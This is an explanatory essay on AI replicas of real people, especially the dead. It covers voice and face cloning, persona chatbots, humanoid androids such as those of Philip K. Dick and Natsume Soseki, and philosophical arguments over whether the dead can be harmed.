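# AI Replicas of Real People and the Consent of the Dead

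## What a replica of a real person is and how one is made

An AI replica of a real person is a computer system or computer-controlled robot that looks, sounds or talks like one particular person. That person, who may be alive or dead, is called the source person. Unlike photographs and home videos, which store what somebody once did, a replica responds to its user, and its responses nearly always include words the source person never spoke.

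*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) traces the practice back to the mid-2010s. In 2016 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. In 2021 Joshua Barbeau became widely known for using the website Project December to chat with a simulation of his fiancée, eight years after her death. The Chinese AI company SenseTime later presented a digital clone of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, which delivered a speech months after he died.

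Replicas of the dead go by several names. "Griefbot" and "deadbot" usually mean a chatbot for people who knew and mourned the source person. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) proposed "generative ghost" for systems that can produce new content in character. The terms overlap, but some replicas fit only one. Fredbot, which the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in memory of his father Fred, answers descendants only with exact quotations from Fred's letters and other papers, so it is a griefbot but not a generative ghost. The Van Gogh chatbot that the Musée d'Orsay in Paris commissioned from a start-up is not a griefbot, because no one alive knew him.

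A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise that person. Builders of replicas can copy appearance, voice and manner of speaking separately. Manner of speaking includes favourite words, rhythm, humour, opinions and memories. Chinese start-ups have sold moving, speaking portraits made from one uploaded photograph for as little as 20 yuan (about three dollars). Project December copied the manner of Barbeau's fiancée in text alone. Some builders put the replica into a humanoid robot.

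### From photographs to a talking face

The builder starts with a portrait and speech audio. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video generation, describes two early systems. Wav2Lip edits only the mouth region to match the lips to the sound, while SadTalker predicts expression and head position for a three-dimensional model of the face. Later systems such as EMO and Hallo generate the whole moving portrait from the audio with a diffusion model, a network that starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an image. Live conversation also requires speed. MuseTalk reaches 30 frames a second, at a small picture size, on one V100 graphics processor. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) explains that other recent systems run in real time by first learning a compact space of possible head motions and then generating within it.

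A photograph doesn't record how a person moves. According to *Avatar V* (2026), methods that start from a single image lack the talking rhythm and habitual expressions that a video would supply. Three photographs of a dead father therefore produce a portrait with his features, but its smile comes from other people's faces in the training data.

### From a short recording to a voice

A voice clone is a speech model that produces new words in one person's voice. The current method is zero-shot cloning, which requires no training on the new speaker. The user supplies a few seconds of reference audio and any text, and the model reads the text in that voice, as *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) describes.

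Cloning a voice can take only a small change to an existing model. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) adds one layer to a model that generates video with sound, trains it briefly, and gives it the reference clip in two forms. The encoded clip goes at the start of the audio stream, so that the new sound continues from it. A speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice as a whole, adjusts the new audio throughout. In a test with 30 speakers, three speaker-recognition networks scored the results as closer to the real voices than the output of five dedicated cloning systems.

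For *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) played pairs of recordings to 1,290 listeners and asked whether both came from the same speaker. The voices belonged to 100 celebrities, and a commercial system made the clones from short clips of interviews and podcasts. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of the same person and 26% for recordings of two different people. However, listeners could not pick out the speaker's name in 78% of trials, and earlier research found that people who know a voice are less likely to mistake one speaker for two. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a widow would judge a clone of her husband.

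### From messages and memories to a persona

In most current replicas, a large language model generates the words that the face and voice deliver. Such a model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Builders can make it talk like one person in three ways.

Prompting means telling the model in plain language whom to imitate. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), 16 bereaved volunteers each wrote a brief description of a dead relative or friend. An operator gave GPT-4 only that volunteer's description, told it to answer as the dead person, and relayed its replies through a chat window with light editing.

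Retrieval adds the source person's own words to the model's prompt. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a replica of the paper's lead author from 434,085 messages that he and his correspondents had exchanged on six platforms. Software split the archive into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and indexed them by meaning. For each new chat message, it found the 50 most similar chunks and put them into the prompt with a personality profile, notes on his style and a 2,400-word autobiography. The prompt was about 31,000 tokens long, and each call to the model cost about four cents.

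In fine-tuning, the builder continues training the model on the source person's messages until its parameters shift towards that person's habits. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, compared the methods on one volunteer's private archive of 72,652 messages. Fine-tuning reproduced the tone and brevity of daily chat. Retrieval did better on opinions because it could find what the volunteer had written, and combining the two worked best. When asked to choose between big and small cities, the volunteer picked big ones. With fine-tuning alone, the reply was that both were appealing, followed by the same question back to the asker. A combined system's reply was that small cities were too slow.

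Friends are harder to fool than strangers. Seven friends ranked the volunteer's real replies first more often than any machine's, whereas five strangers who had only a short profile preferred some of the machine replies. In Shi, Jimenez and colleagues' *IMPersona* (2025), people mistook a fine-tuned model with a memory system for the real individual in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best prompting. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 of the lead author's friends and coworkers chat with him and his replica at once. They picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to tell whether they did better than guessing. The signs of the replica were too many emojis, his catchphrase appearing too early in the conversation, and few facts about his life, even when the archive contained them.

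Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, found a related weakness. They gave six models a sample of an ordinary reviewer's writing and asked for a new text in the same style. Most failed to match the style, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, copied sentences and phrases from the sample far more than any human author did. Stronger models will probably do better than some of these results suggest, because Wellyanto and colleagues used an outdated version of Gemini and Guo and colleagues used a small open model.

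### One parent, 30 voicemails and 2,000 texts

A woman who dies might leave her daughter 30 voicemails and 2,000 text messages. If the voicemails average 20 seconds, they add up to ten minutes of speech, far more than zero-shot voice cloning needs. At seven words each, a typical length for chat messages, the texts come to 14,000 words, which easily fit into one prompt. That is less than 3% of the archive that Guo and colleagues used, so there would be little data for fine-tuning. The daughter would most likely paste everything into a prompt and add a description of her mother.

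The daughter's own choices will shape the replica. Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with such replicas for at least a month. One user left out anything that might shame the family. Another corrected the chatbot mid-conversation: "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." The texts also limit the replica, since they show how the mother wrote to her daughter but not how she talked to her sister or her boss.

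The finished replica will mix three kinds of speech. Recorded speech repeats words that the mother produced, and somebody can point to the message. Inferred speech is new, but the messages contain evidence for its content. Invented speech has no support in the material. The daughter might meet all of them in one conversation:

| What she hears | Basis in the material | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A voicemail from last March, played back | The mother spoke these words | Recorded |
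| "Fine, do what you like", in the cloned voice | The mother typed this and never spoke it | Recorded words, invented delivery |
| "Don't take that flat, you'd hate the drive" | Dozens of texts complain about driving; none mentions the flat | Inferred |
| "I was so nervous the morning you were born" | Nothing | Invented |

Text messages are awkward to reproduce in a cloned voice because the written words can leave the tone unclear. "Fine, do what you like" can be a blessing or a reproach, depending on the tone the speech model generates.

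Inferred and invented speech are also harder to tell apart than the table makes it look. One way to check is to ask the same model the same question without the mother's messages. If the answer stays the same, it came from the model's general picture of mothers. This seems to happen often. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports on models that were given a person's writing and then filled in a personality questionnaire as that person. In many set-ups, the answers stayed close to the population average. Richer material can help. According to *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), simulations based on two-hour interviews matched people's answers to a standard American survey 72.8% of the time, while the people matched their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. But in another set of experiments, which used hundreds of survey answers per person, the simulated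 and real answers had an average correlation of only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those researchers could check the simulated answers with the living person, which the daughter cannot do because her mother is dead.

Invented lines don't reliably sound false, either. One of Manning and colleagues' participants was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where the chatbot had got it. Another stopped believing in the replica of his stepfather after a single greeting that the man would never have used. Morris and Brubaker list such plausible falsehoods among the risks to a dead person's reputation. A builder can prevent them by allowing only quotations, as Kurzweil did with Fredbot, but then the replica can't say anything about the flat.

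### Speaking as the dead or about them

A first-person replica speaks as the source person ("I love tulips"). A third-person replica speaks about the source person ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). Morris and Brubaker call these reincarnation and representation. One practical advantage of the third person is that the narrator can attach a source or a doubt to each claim, as in "she often texted you that she hated driving, so she might have advised against the flat." This is harder in the first person, because people do not usually cite sources for their own opinions.

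Using the third person, however, does not guarantee that a replica will avoid inventing details or that users will treat it as a narrator. In Manning and colleagues' study, a third-person replica described how a grandmother might have spoken "with a slight shake of the head". A model can easily make up such a detail, but the granddaughter found it true to character. Several users began addressing the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself as speaking about them, while nobody treated a first-person replica as a narrator.

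### Who commissions a replica

The person who commissions a replica largely decides what material goes into it. Some people order their own while alive. HereAfter AI interviews its customers and records their stories, which relatives can later hear by asking a chatbot questions. DeepBrain AI's Re;memory service begins with seven hours of filming and interviews. Relatives and friends usually start after the death with whatever material they have, as Kuyda and Barbeau did. Others can also build the replica for them. A South Korean media company made a virtual-reality version of Na-yeon, a young girl who had died, for her mother, and 19 million people have streamed the video of the mother meeting it.

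Companies and institutions commission replicas of people they have a stake in, as SenseTime did with its founder, or of people the public wants to meet, such as Van Gogh. Strangers also make replicas. Fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him without asking his parents, who were outraged.

A stranger can replicate a celebrity far more easily than a private person. A celebrity's interviews and recordings are public, and Gupta and Ishihara point out that language models may already have learned the style of well-known people from their large public record. A private person's messages are stored on a few phones, which normally limits the possible builders to family, friends and the platforms that store the data. This offers limited protection, because everyone who exchanged messages with that person may also have copies. The archive behind Wellyanto and colleagues'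 replica of one man involves 2,949 other people.

Spitale and Germani sort replicas of the dead along nine dimensions: timing, consent, data source, interaction, fidelity and disclosure, purpose, audience, ownership, and how far the system acts on its own initiative. The scheme is most useful for showing which choices tend to occur together. What they call a legacy avatar is typically made before the death, uses interviews the person gave for the purpose, and is clearly labeled. A private griefbot is typically made afterwards from chats and social media, with a relative's permission or nobody's. The last dimension also affects how much of a replica's speech is inferred or invented. A replica that takes in new events and changes over the years, which Morris and Brubaker call "evolving", has to infer or invent more the longer it runs.

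### Services and cloning in 2026

Commercial services fall roughly into two groups, archives and generators. Nieto McAvoy's *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* (2025) describes how she and her colleagues uploaded their own videos, messages and voice notes to several of these services. The archives sorted a person's stories by theme and guided the user through them. The generators held conversations, which became more artificial as the testers supplied more about themselves, with stiff replies that repeated the testers' own phrases. When death came up, one bot suggested talking about something more cheerful. StoryFile, which offers interactive video interviews that the source person records in advance, is an archive. Project December is a generator, as are the services of Silicon Intelligence and Super Brain. Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?*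 (2024) reports that these two companies work from a dead person's texts, photographs, audio and video.

Many people now make replicas without a specialised service. Of Li and Lan's 26 interviewees, 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and search a user's Apple Messages, so a daughter who kept her mother's texts on her computer no longer has to export them before asking ChatGPT to imitate them.

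Voice is the easiest part of a person to copy, and ten seconds of a voicemail greeting is enough to do it. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to simulated scam calls did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. New speech models include voice cloning, and the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) warns that its model may enable impersonation and voice synthesis without consent. Faces are nearly as easy to copy. One portrait and an audio track are enough to generate a talking head in real time, although reproducing the person's own expressions still requires video. Persona is harder, and a chatbot given ten years of someone's private messages could still give itself away to a friend by using too many emojis.

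## Humanoid robots with a particular person's face

A cloned voice or a talking portrait disappears when the user closes the app. Some builders instead put the replica into an android, a humanoid robot with artificial skin and a human face. An android can run the same software as a chatbot, but it is an object that somebody has to house, repair and eventually get rid of.

A robot with a particular person's face stays in the room when nobody is talking to it, and people can touch it. The Chinese robot maker UBTech launched its U1 androids in Shenzhen in June 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026) includes a photograph of a woman at the launch feeling the face of one.

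Builders also have to choose one age and, usually, one pose for the robot. Software can show a dead father at both 30 and 70, but an android of him has one face until somebody makes another. Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University who built an android of himself, has told interviewers that he had cosmetic treatment to keep looking like it.

Ownership also works differently for an android. Three sisters can each run a chatbot made from their mother's messages, but an android of her stands in one sister's house, and that sister can lend or sell it. In *よみがえる故人たち*, an article on reviving the dead with AI and robots, the Tokyo lawyer Kensaku Fukui compares an android with a photograph. Someone who discovers that a colleague uses their photograph as phone wallpaper may be flattered. If the colleague has ordered an android made from their social media videos and talks to it at home every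 day, Fukui likens the situation to a psychological thriller.

### Philip K. Dick

In 2005 the roboticist David Hanson and a team of artists, programmers and literary scholars built an android of the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick, who had died in 1982. According to Hanson Robotics' *Philip K Dick*, the team drew on thousands of pages of Dick's journals, letters and published writings. The android could hold a conversation. Reactor's *How to Build an Android*, an excerpt from a book by a researcher who worked alongside the team, describes a head made of plastic, wire and a synthetic skin called Frubber, and a mannequin body dressed in clothes that Dick had worn and his estate had donated.

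In the Philip K. Dick Trust's *Philip K. Dick Press Release* (2005), Dick's daughters Laura and Isa said they believed the builders of the android had not needed the Trust's permission, because it was a piece of interpretive art. The builders had nevertheless consulted them at every stage, and they supported the project because its aims matched their father's concerns. Dick's novels about machines that pass for people are weak evidence that he would have been a willing subject, since a novelist can write about androids without wanting an android made of himself.

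In late 2005 Hanson set out to show the android to engineers at Google. He fell asleep on the plane, changed flights in Las Vegas and left the head in a sports bag in the overhead compartment. Nobody has found it. Six years later Hanson Robotics and the Dutch broadcaster VPRO made a new version, with 36 motors to move its face.

### Ishiguro's living models and Natsume Soseki

Most of the people Ishiguro copied in his early androids were alive and could watch what the copy did and object. In 2006 he made a remotely operated android of himself. In 2015 an android of the Japanese television personality Matsuko Deluxe co-hosted a programme with its model for six months. Ishiguro, Kishi and Yoshimuta (2017), in *アンドロイドメディアの可能性とマツコロイド*, call it the first show in television history with an android as host. Ishiguro's young daughter, the model for one of his first androids, is a harder case because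 she was too young to weigh the decision and her father made it for her.

The novelist Natsume Soseki died in 1916. A century later, Ishiguro's laboratory and Nishogakusha University in Tokyo built an android of him to read his books aloud and reproduce his lectures. Osaka University's *Android portrait of literary legend Natsume Soseki completed* (2016) describes the android as a man of about 45, Soseki's age in the familiar portrait on Japan's old 1,000-yen note. Soseki could not have foreseen the question of permission. His grandson Fusanosuke Natsume, a manga critic, recorded samples for the android's voice.

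The literary scholar Reiko Abe Auestad (2017) saw the android at a centenary symposium and felt for a moment that she had met the man himself. Otake (2016) had reported that its first line to the press was a request to be excused for remaining seated.

The Soseki android has no AI. Shimada, a linguist on the project, explains in *位相論・ポライトネス理論から見た「文豪アンドロイド」の対話設計* (2019) that people write a script, software turns it into speech, and an operator plays each line at the right moment. No living relative remembers how Soseki talked. The team can infer something about his speech from his class, his period and his Tokyo birth, but some listeners find standard modern Japanese too colourless for him and ask for the rougher speech of the old city.

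Shimada also reports a failed experiment. Engineers on the project expected people to give more elevated answers to a famous novelist than to an anonymous android. In their script, the Soseki android asked the participant to explain a modern rumour about Soseki, then pressed for a more concrete answer and then a more objective one. People in the pilot test felt as if they were in a hostile job interview, and several said they had broken into a sweat. The android had been built for lectures and could not nod or show interest. Shimada warns that such rudeness can damage people's opinion of Soseki's character, although whoever wrote the script was responsible for it.

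### The Japanese debate on androids of the dead

In August 2018 Nishogakusha University held a symposium called "Who Has A Right to Revive Soseki". Ishiguro, Fukui and other speakers each drafted basic principles for androids of great people, and the drafts were later published as a book. Fukui regards them as a starting point for discussion. He thinks many relatives and colleagues would respect a person's written refusal to become an android even if the law didn't require it.

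The argument intensified in 2019, when the broadcaster NHK presented a computer-generated Hibari Misora, a singer who had died thirty years before, performing a new song. Her family had cooperated fully. Many viewers were moved, but the musician Tatsuro Yamashita called it blasphemy, and an old friend of the singer said it was painful because her memory of Misora seemed to be crumbling.

Ishiguro explained the reaction with the uncanny valley, the idea that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, recoil when the likeness is close but imperfect, and warm to them again when it improves further. If he is right, better engineering will remove most of the objections. Fukui instead expects ethical objections to grow with the likeness, because an audience that senses a personality in the machine will feel that somebody has raised the dead. He points out that people criticise an actor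 for a poor impersonation but rarely call it blasphemous, since they know the actor is someone else.

The Misora case cannot settle the disagreement, because viewers were reacting to both a flawed copy and the revival of a singer. Fukui concedes that the copy's appearance was not first-rate and that many complaints were about the poor resemblance. Separating the two reactions would require a copy that people could not fault. The case does show that a family's agreement may not be enough to satisfy the public.

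### Walt Disney

In July 2025, the Walt Disney Company opened a show at Disneyland in California with a moving figure of its founder, Walt Disney, who died in 1966. The figure speaks through recordings of Disney's voice, so editors chose the sentences but did not invent them. Disney himself had presented a moving, speaking figure of Abraham Lincoln at the New York World's Fair in 1964, a century after Lincoln's presidency.

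Walt Disney's granddaughter Joanna Miller objected publicly after the Walt Disney Company announced its plan for a robotic figure of him. She called the figure dehumanizing and argued that no machine could reproduce the casual way he talked. She also said she had heard that he told an employee he never wanted to become a robot. The company replied that it had worked with members of the family and with the Walt Disney Family Museum, which Miller's mother had founded.

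Both accounts could be true, because relatives can disagree. The company was also in a stronger position than Hanson, because it had bought the rights to Disney's name and likeness from the family's firm in 1981. But it had no clear statement from Disney himself, and Miller's report, if accurate, is the closest thing to one.

### What UBTech sells and what it plans

UBTech sells three versions of the U1. The half-body Lite costs 119,800 yuan (about $18,000), the full-body Pro costs 169,800 yuan, and the Ultra costs 880,000 yuan for the female version and 990,000 yuan for the male (Global Times, *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’*, 2026). Only adults may buy or operate one.

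UBTECH (2026) reported 13,361 cumulative orders in its launch announcement. Many buyers had committed little money. Sixth Tone's *China’s Lifelike Emotional Companion Bots Go on Sale* reported that the presale required a refundable deposit of 3,000 yuan, 2.5% of the lowest price. Tom's Guide's *Meet the mass-produced humanoid robot that wants to steal your face* gave 16 September 2026 as the date for the first deliveries.

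UBTech announced that it would donate 100 customised U1 robots during 2026, using 3D facial reconstruction and a copied voiceprint to "recreate designated individuals". The recipients would include children growing up apart from one or both parents, older people living alone, and families in difficulty. UBTech did not mention the dead in the announcement, and the children's absent parents may well be alive and working in another city.

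The idea that UBTech's U1 robot could copy dead relatives comes from press coverage of its launch. Ulanoff (2026) wrote in *UBTech just introduced its first full-size Ultra-Bionic humanoid robot* that the U1 could eventually look like a lost loved one. Mehrotra (2026) wrote in *China’s UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* that the company envisions versions with a chosen person's face and voice. The published prices are for the standard models.

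In its announcement, UBTech did not say whose permission it would seek. Some of the 100 robots are for children, although UBTech limits the U1 to adult users. The customisation covers the face and voice, but the standard male body is 183 centimetres tall and the female body 168. Unless UBTech also changes the body, a replica of a grandmother who was 150 centimetres tall would be 18 centimetres taller than she was.

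Chinese rules on AI services that imitate people and form emotional ties with users took effect on 15 July 2026, two weeks after the launch. In a law firm's guide, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat these rules, draft rules on digital humans and new standards for humanoid robots as one system that extends from chat to physical robots.

### A dead person's face with a stock voice, and the reverse

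Hanson Robotics used a commercial text-to-speech product for its android of the late Philip K. Dick, according to Speech Technology's *Hanson Robotics Selects Acapela to Speak for Philip K. Dick Robot*, and the voice sounded tinny and electronic. The android was still a replica of Dick, because his face was enough for people to recognise him.

The wrong voice matters more to listeners who knew the person. A fan who knows Dick only from book jackets has no voice to compare it with, but Dick's daughters would notice at once. Nobody alive can tell whether the Soseki android, which speaks in his grandson's voice, sounds like him. If an android of a man who died last year spoke in his nephew's voice, people who knew them both would recognize it as the nephew's.

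Suppose a widow buys a standard U1 and installs a clone of her husband's voice. Only visitors who knew him will recognise him, and only when the robot speaks. The robot is a replica because it sounds like him, but it doesn't copy his body. Recognition was also the issue when American actors sued over robots that resembled them.

If she wants to stop, she can delete the voice and sell the robot, which is then an ordinary one. Erasing every file from the first android would still leave her with a robot in the house that has her husband's face.

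A third combination pairs the person's face and voice with someone else's words. Fukui describes an android of the actor Shintaro Katsu that talked with his widow, Tamao Nakamura, and coached high-school drama students. A hidden actor spoke for the android, which had no AI, and software converted the speech into Katsu's voice. Fukui found it extremely convincing, which suggests that a physical copy can hide the real source of its words better than a chat window can.

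### Exact, partial or mechanical

In the Japanese debate over replicas, Ishiguro favors an exact likeness, while other builders deliberately leave something out. Takagi (2024), in *故人を模した人形における死者の見顕し*, studied two kinds of doll that Japanese families commission in the likeness of dead relatives and compared them with the artificial Misora. She attributes the dolls' appeal to the room they leave for the mourner to find the dead person in them, and suggests "subtraction" as a principle for future replicas.

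The playwright Oriza Hirata wrote a part for the Soseki android, which cannot walk and moves its upper body stiffly. According to Ishimizu's (2018) review, the android sits throughout the play, and Hirata made it seem more human through pauses, the order of the lines and a live actress's responses. Ishimizu's sympathy for the android grew as the play went on. One reviewer's response is weak evidence, but the method is cheap and doesn't need better motors.

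The artist Etsuko Ichihara, whose essay appears in the business federation's magazine (Keidanren (2022)), began adapting an ordinary household robot in 2015 after her grandmother's death. People record their face, gestures and voice while alive, and the robot imitates them after they die. The method requires the person's permission, because they have to sit for the recording. Ichihara first planned a chatbot to preserve conversation, then decided that gestures and physical habits carried more of a person's character. A plastic robot that tilts its head as the person did is therefore a partial bodily copy, even though nobody could mistake it for them.

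Ichihara expected outrage in Japan, but people there accepted the work readily, which she attributes to a tradition of seeing life in objects. People who saw it abroad mostly liked it too, though it surprised many Europeans. Most of the disgust came from readers of news stories about it. These are her own impressions, and visitors to an art exhibition are more open to strange robots than most people.

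### Switching it off and getting rid of it

UBTech designed the U1 to start interactions itself, without a wake word, by sensing what is happening around it, whereas a chatbot waits until somebody opens it. A replica of a dead husband with this feature might start talking to its owner unprompted. The owner needs a physical switch, and the builder has to decide what the face does when the power goes off, since an android that freezes with its eyes open may be worse than one that talks.

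Ichihara's robot stops by itself after 49 days, the period when, in Buddhist belief, the soul of the dead still wanders the earth. The fixed end means the family does not have to choose the day, but it suits some mourners badly because people grieve at different speeds.

Without such a limit, the body will still fail eventually. After Sony stopped making its robot dog Aibo and repairs became impossible, 100 of the dogs received a funeral at their owners' request. People are therefore unlikely to simply discard a worn-out robot copy of someone's mother as electronic waste.

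Resale raises even harder problems. In Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy stories, which Fukui discusses, Dr Tenma builds a robot to replace his dead son, comes to hate it for not being human enough, and sells it to a robot circus. A real buyer would acquire the dead person's face and perhaps a record of the family's life. UBTech promises that users own their data and that the robot processes as much as possible locally. Local storage keeps the data out of the company's hands, but anything the owner forgets to erase goes to the buyer with the robot.

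An end-of-life plan for the android, agreed at purchase, could deal with most of this. The maker could agree to take the android back, remove and destroy the face, and delete the voice, leaving the rest for parts. The plan should also name someone to carry it out, because a widow who orders a copy of her husband may die before it breaks, and her heirs may never have met him.

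## Whether the dead can be wronged

Joanna Miller objected to the Disneyland figure partly on behalf of her grandfather, Walt Disney, who she had heard never wanted to become a robot. But he had been dead for nearly 60 years, and philosophers disagree about whether anything done with his likeness in 2025 could be bad for him.

People who object to a replica on the dead person's behalf may mean that the person has been harmed, wronged or disrespected. Harming people means making their lives go worse. Wronging them means failing to do something one owes them, such as keeping a promise. Disrespect means treating someone or something with less regard than it deserves, and people can disrespect even a grave or a flag. Most of the philosophical debate is about harm and assumes there is no afterlife, since a dead person who still had experiences could suffer in the ordinary way.

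### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BCE) held that death is nothing to us, because it has not come while we exist and we no longer exist once it has come. He was writing about death, but his reasoning also covers what happens afterwards. Applied to a replica, it goes like this:

1. A harm needs a subject, meaning somebody who exists at the time of the harm.
2. A person stops existing at death.
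3. Somebody makes the replica after the source person's death.
4. Therefore the replica cannot harm the source person.

The first premise requires only that a person exist when the harm reaches them. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) imagines a company that dumps toxic waste near the house where a boy called Jules will be born two years later. The company can harm Jules, although he doesn't exist when it acts, because he will exist when the waste affects him. A dead person will not exist at any later time.

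Epicurus's second reason, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his view, is hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain are good or bad in themselves and that anything else is bad for people only if it leads to pain. A replica causes no pain to the dead person it copies, so a hedonist would say it does not harm that person. Anyone who thinks replicas can harm the dead must therefore answer both the claim that harm requires experience and the claim that it requires an existing subject.

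Someone can accept all this and still think death itself is bad, because it may deprive a person of good years. A replica made afterwards doesn't deprive them of any.

### Harm to the person who once lived

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) argues against the idea that harm requires experience. He describes a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back while treating him politely to his face. If harm requires experience, the man suffers no misfortune as long as he never finds out. Nagel finds this implausible, because the natural explanation of why discovering a betrayal hurts is that being betrayed is already bad. In another of his examples, which resembles a false replica, the public comes to believe after an author's death that his brother wrote all his books.

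Nagel also questions whether someone must exist at the time of a harm to be harmed by it. He imagines a brain injury that reduces an intelligent adult to the mental state of a contented baby. The patient doesn't mind, and nobody thinks a contented baby is unfortunate, but we pity the adult he used to be. Nagel concludes that a misfortune can belong to a person without having a definite date, just as Abraham Lincoln was taller than Louis XIV though it makes no sense to ask when. On this view, breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man.

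George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) dates the harm to the person's lifetime. Hauskeller (2017), in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead*, explains that Pitcher separates the "post-mortem person", who does not exist, from the "ante-mortem person", who lived and had wishes. For Pitcher, an event harms people when it goes against their more important desires and interests, many of which concern what happens after death. His example is the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If an inherited condition had made the early death inevitable, Berkeley would have had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it and even if he had died first.

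In a 1977 paper, Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, treated harm as the invasion of an interest and suggested that interests themselves suffer the harm, so that an interest could outlive its owner. He withdrew that suggestion in *Harm to Others* (1984) because it made each interest look like "a little person in its own right", and adopted Pitcher's view instead.

Suppose a woman says in 2024 that she wants nobody to make a chatbot of her. She dies in 2025, and in 2026 her brother makes one. According to Pitcher and Feinberg, he harms the woman who had that wish in 2024. Legal scholars have applied the idea to replicas. Index on Censorship's *Do the dead have free expression?* (2025) quotes Edina Harbinja, Lilian Edwards and Marisa McVey, who ask whether chatbots of the dead might harm "the deceased's antemortem persona".

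### Why this needs no backward causation

On Pitcher's account, the brother's act in 2026 does not change 2024, because making something true about the past is different from causing something in it. Heathwood gives the example of Mia, a smoker who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, today's cigarette will not have been her last, but the later cigarette will have had no effect on it.

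The brother's chatbot likewise does not change his sister's thoughts or moods in 2024. It only determines whether the wish she had then was one that others would defeat. Pitcher's view also requires the claim that having a wish others will defeat makes a person's life worse. That claim is disputable, but it concerns what is good for people and does not involve causes running backwards.

Hauskeller objects that if it was already true in 2024 that the brother would make the chatbot, then the brother could not have done otherwise, and the future was never open. One reply is that "he will" does not imply "he must". Another, which Heathwood mentions, is that the wish became defeated only in 2026. This reply does not require backward causation, though it may have other problems.

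Hauskeller also objects that on Pitcher's view no life is ever finished. For example, somebody might destroy a philosopher's unpublished masterpiece after his death. A copy turns up 200 years later and makes him famous, but 1,000 years on everybody has forgotten him. His life would seem to get worse, then better, then worse again. Defenders can reply that the life had the same value all along and that only our knowledge of it changed. But then nobody can be sure how well any life went, including their own.

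### The critics

The philosopher Ernest Partridge argued in 1981 that after death no events "can alter a moment of a person's life". He added that an event can defeat a desire only while the desire exists, and that the dead no longer have desires.

Joan Callahan (1987) objected to dating the harm before the act. If the harm happened in 2024, the brother seems to have been guilty then, two years before he did anything. Raymond Belliotti replies that blame can begin with the act even if the harm came earlier.

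James Stacey Taylor accepts that later events can make earlier statements true, as with Mia's cigarette, but he thinks Pitcher's defenders still have to show that harming works the same way. Heathwood believes they can if having a wish that later events defeat is itself a harm. Taylor defends hedonism and so rejects that condition. The dispute therefore comes back to whether there are harms that nobody feels.

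In Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead*, Walter Ott extends Pitcher's reasoning to people who do not exist yet. Suppose a king's policies in 1900 cause a woman's laundromat to fail in 2020. If acts can thwart people's interests after they die, the king's policies thwarted hers before she existed. Pitcher's side can accept this, because she is harmed in 2020, when she wants her business to succeed. Her position is the same as Jules's. On this view, the act can come before or after a person's life, as long as the harm occurs during it.

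Changing desires are a more serious difficulty. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to celebrate his own fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster. Few people would think the son is worse off at 50 for missing a ride he no longer wants. The dead no longer want anything either, so it is unclear why their old wishes should count.

The philosopher Derek Parfit answered that some wishes depend on our continuing to have them and others don't. People who want an afternoon walk want it only if they still feel like it in the afternoon, but people who want to be cremated don't want it only if they still have that wish when the time comes. Heathwood doubts that this is enough. If the six-year-old had insisted on the roller coaster "even if I don't want it then", we would still ignore him. We would also ignore his wish if a blow to the head had removed it, so the difference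 can't just be that he changed his mind and the dead did not.

I think nobody has fully solved this problem.

Some wishes about replicas carry more weight than others. Burkett (2026), in *Does AI-Resurrection Harm the Dead?*, imagines somebody who wants cremation all his life but switches to burial in his last five minutes, and asks which wish should count. The same question arises for a man who refused a replica at 40 and grew curious about one at 70. A refusal that a person maintained until death is a better basis for a complaint than a remark he once made at dinner.

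### Boonin's defence

The fullest recent defence of posthumous harm is *Dead Wrong* (2019) by the American philosopher David Boonin. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, sets out his argument in three premises:

1. One person can inflict a harm on another that the victim never feels.
2. If so, then defeating people's desires harms them.
3. If defeating people's desires harms them, an act can harm them after they are dead.

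An affair that a wife never discovers illustrates the first premise. Her experiences are the same as they would have been with a faithful husband, yet many people think her life has gone worse. Boonin's explanation is that she wanted him to be faithful and he was not. Her husband could also frustrate one of her desires after she dies. Boonin then argues that people have a moral reason not to cause such harms, so it is possible to wrong the dead as well as harm them.

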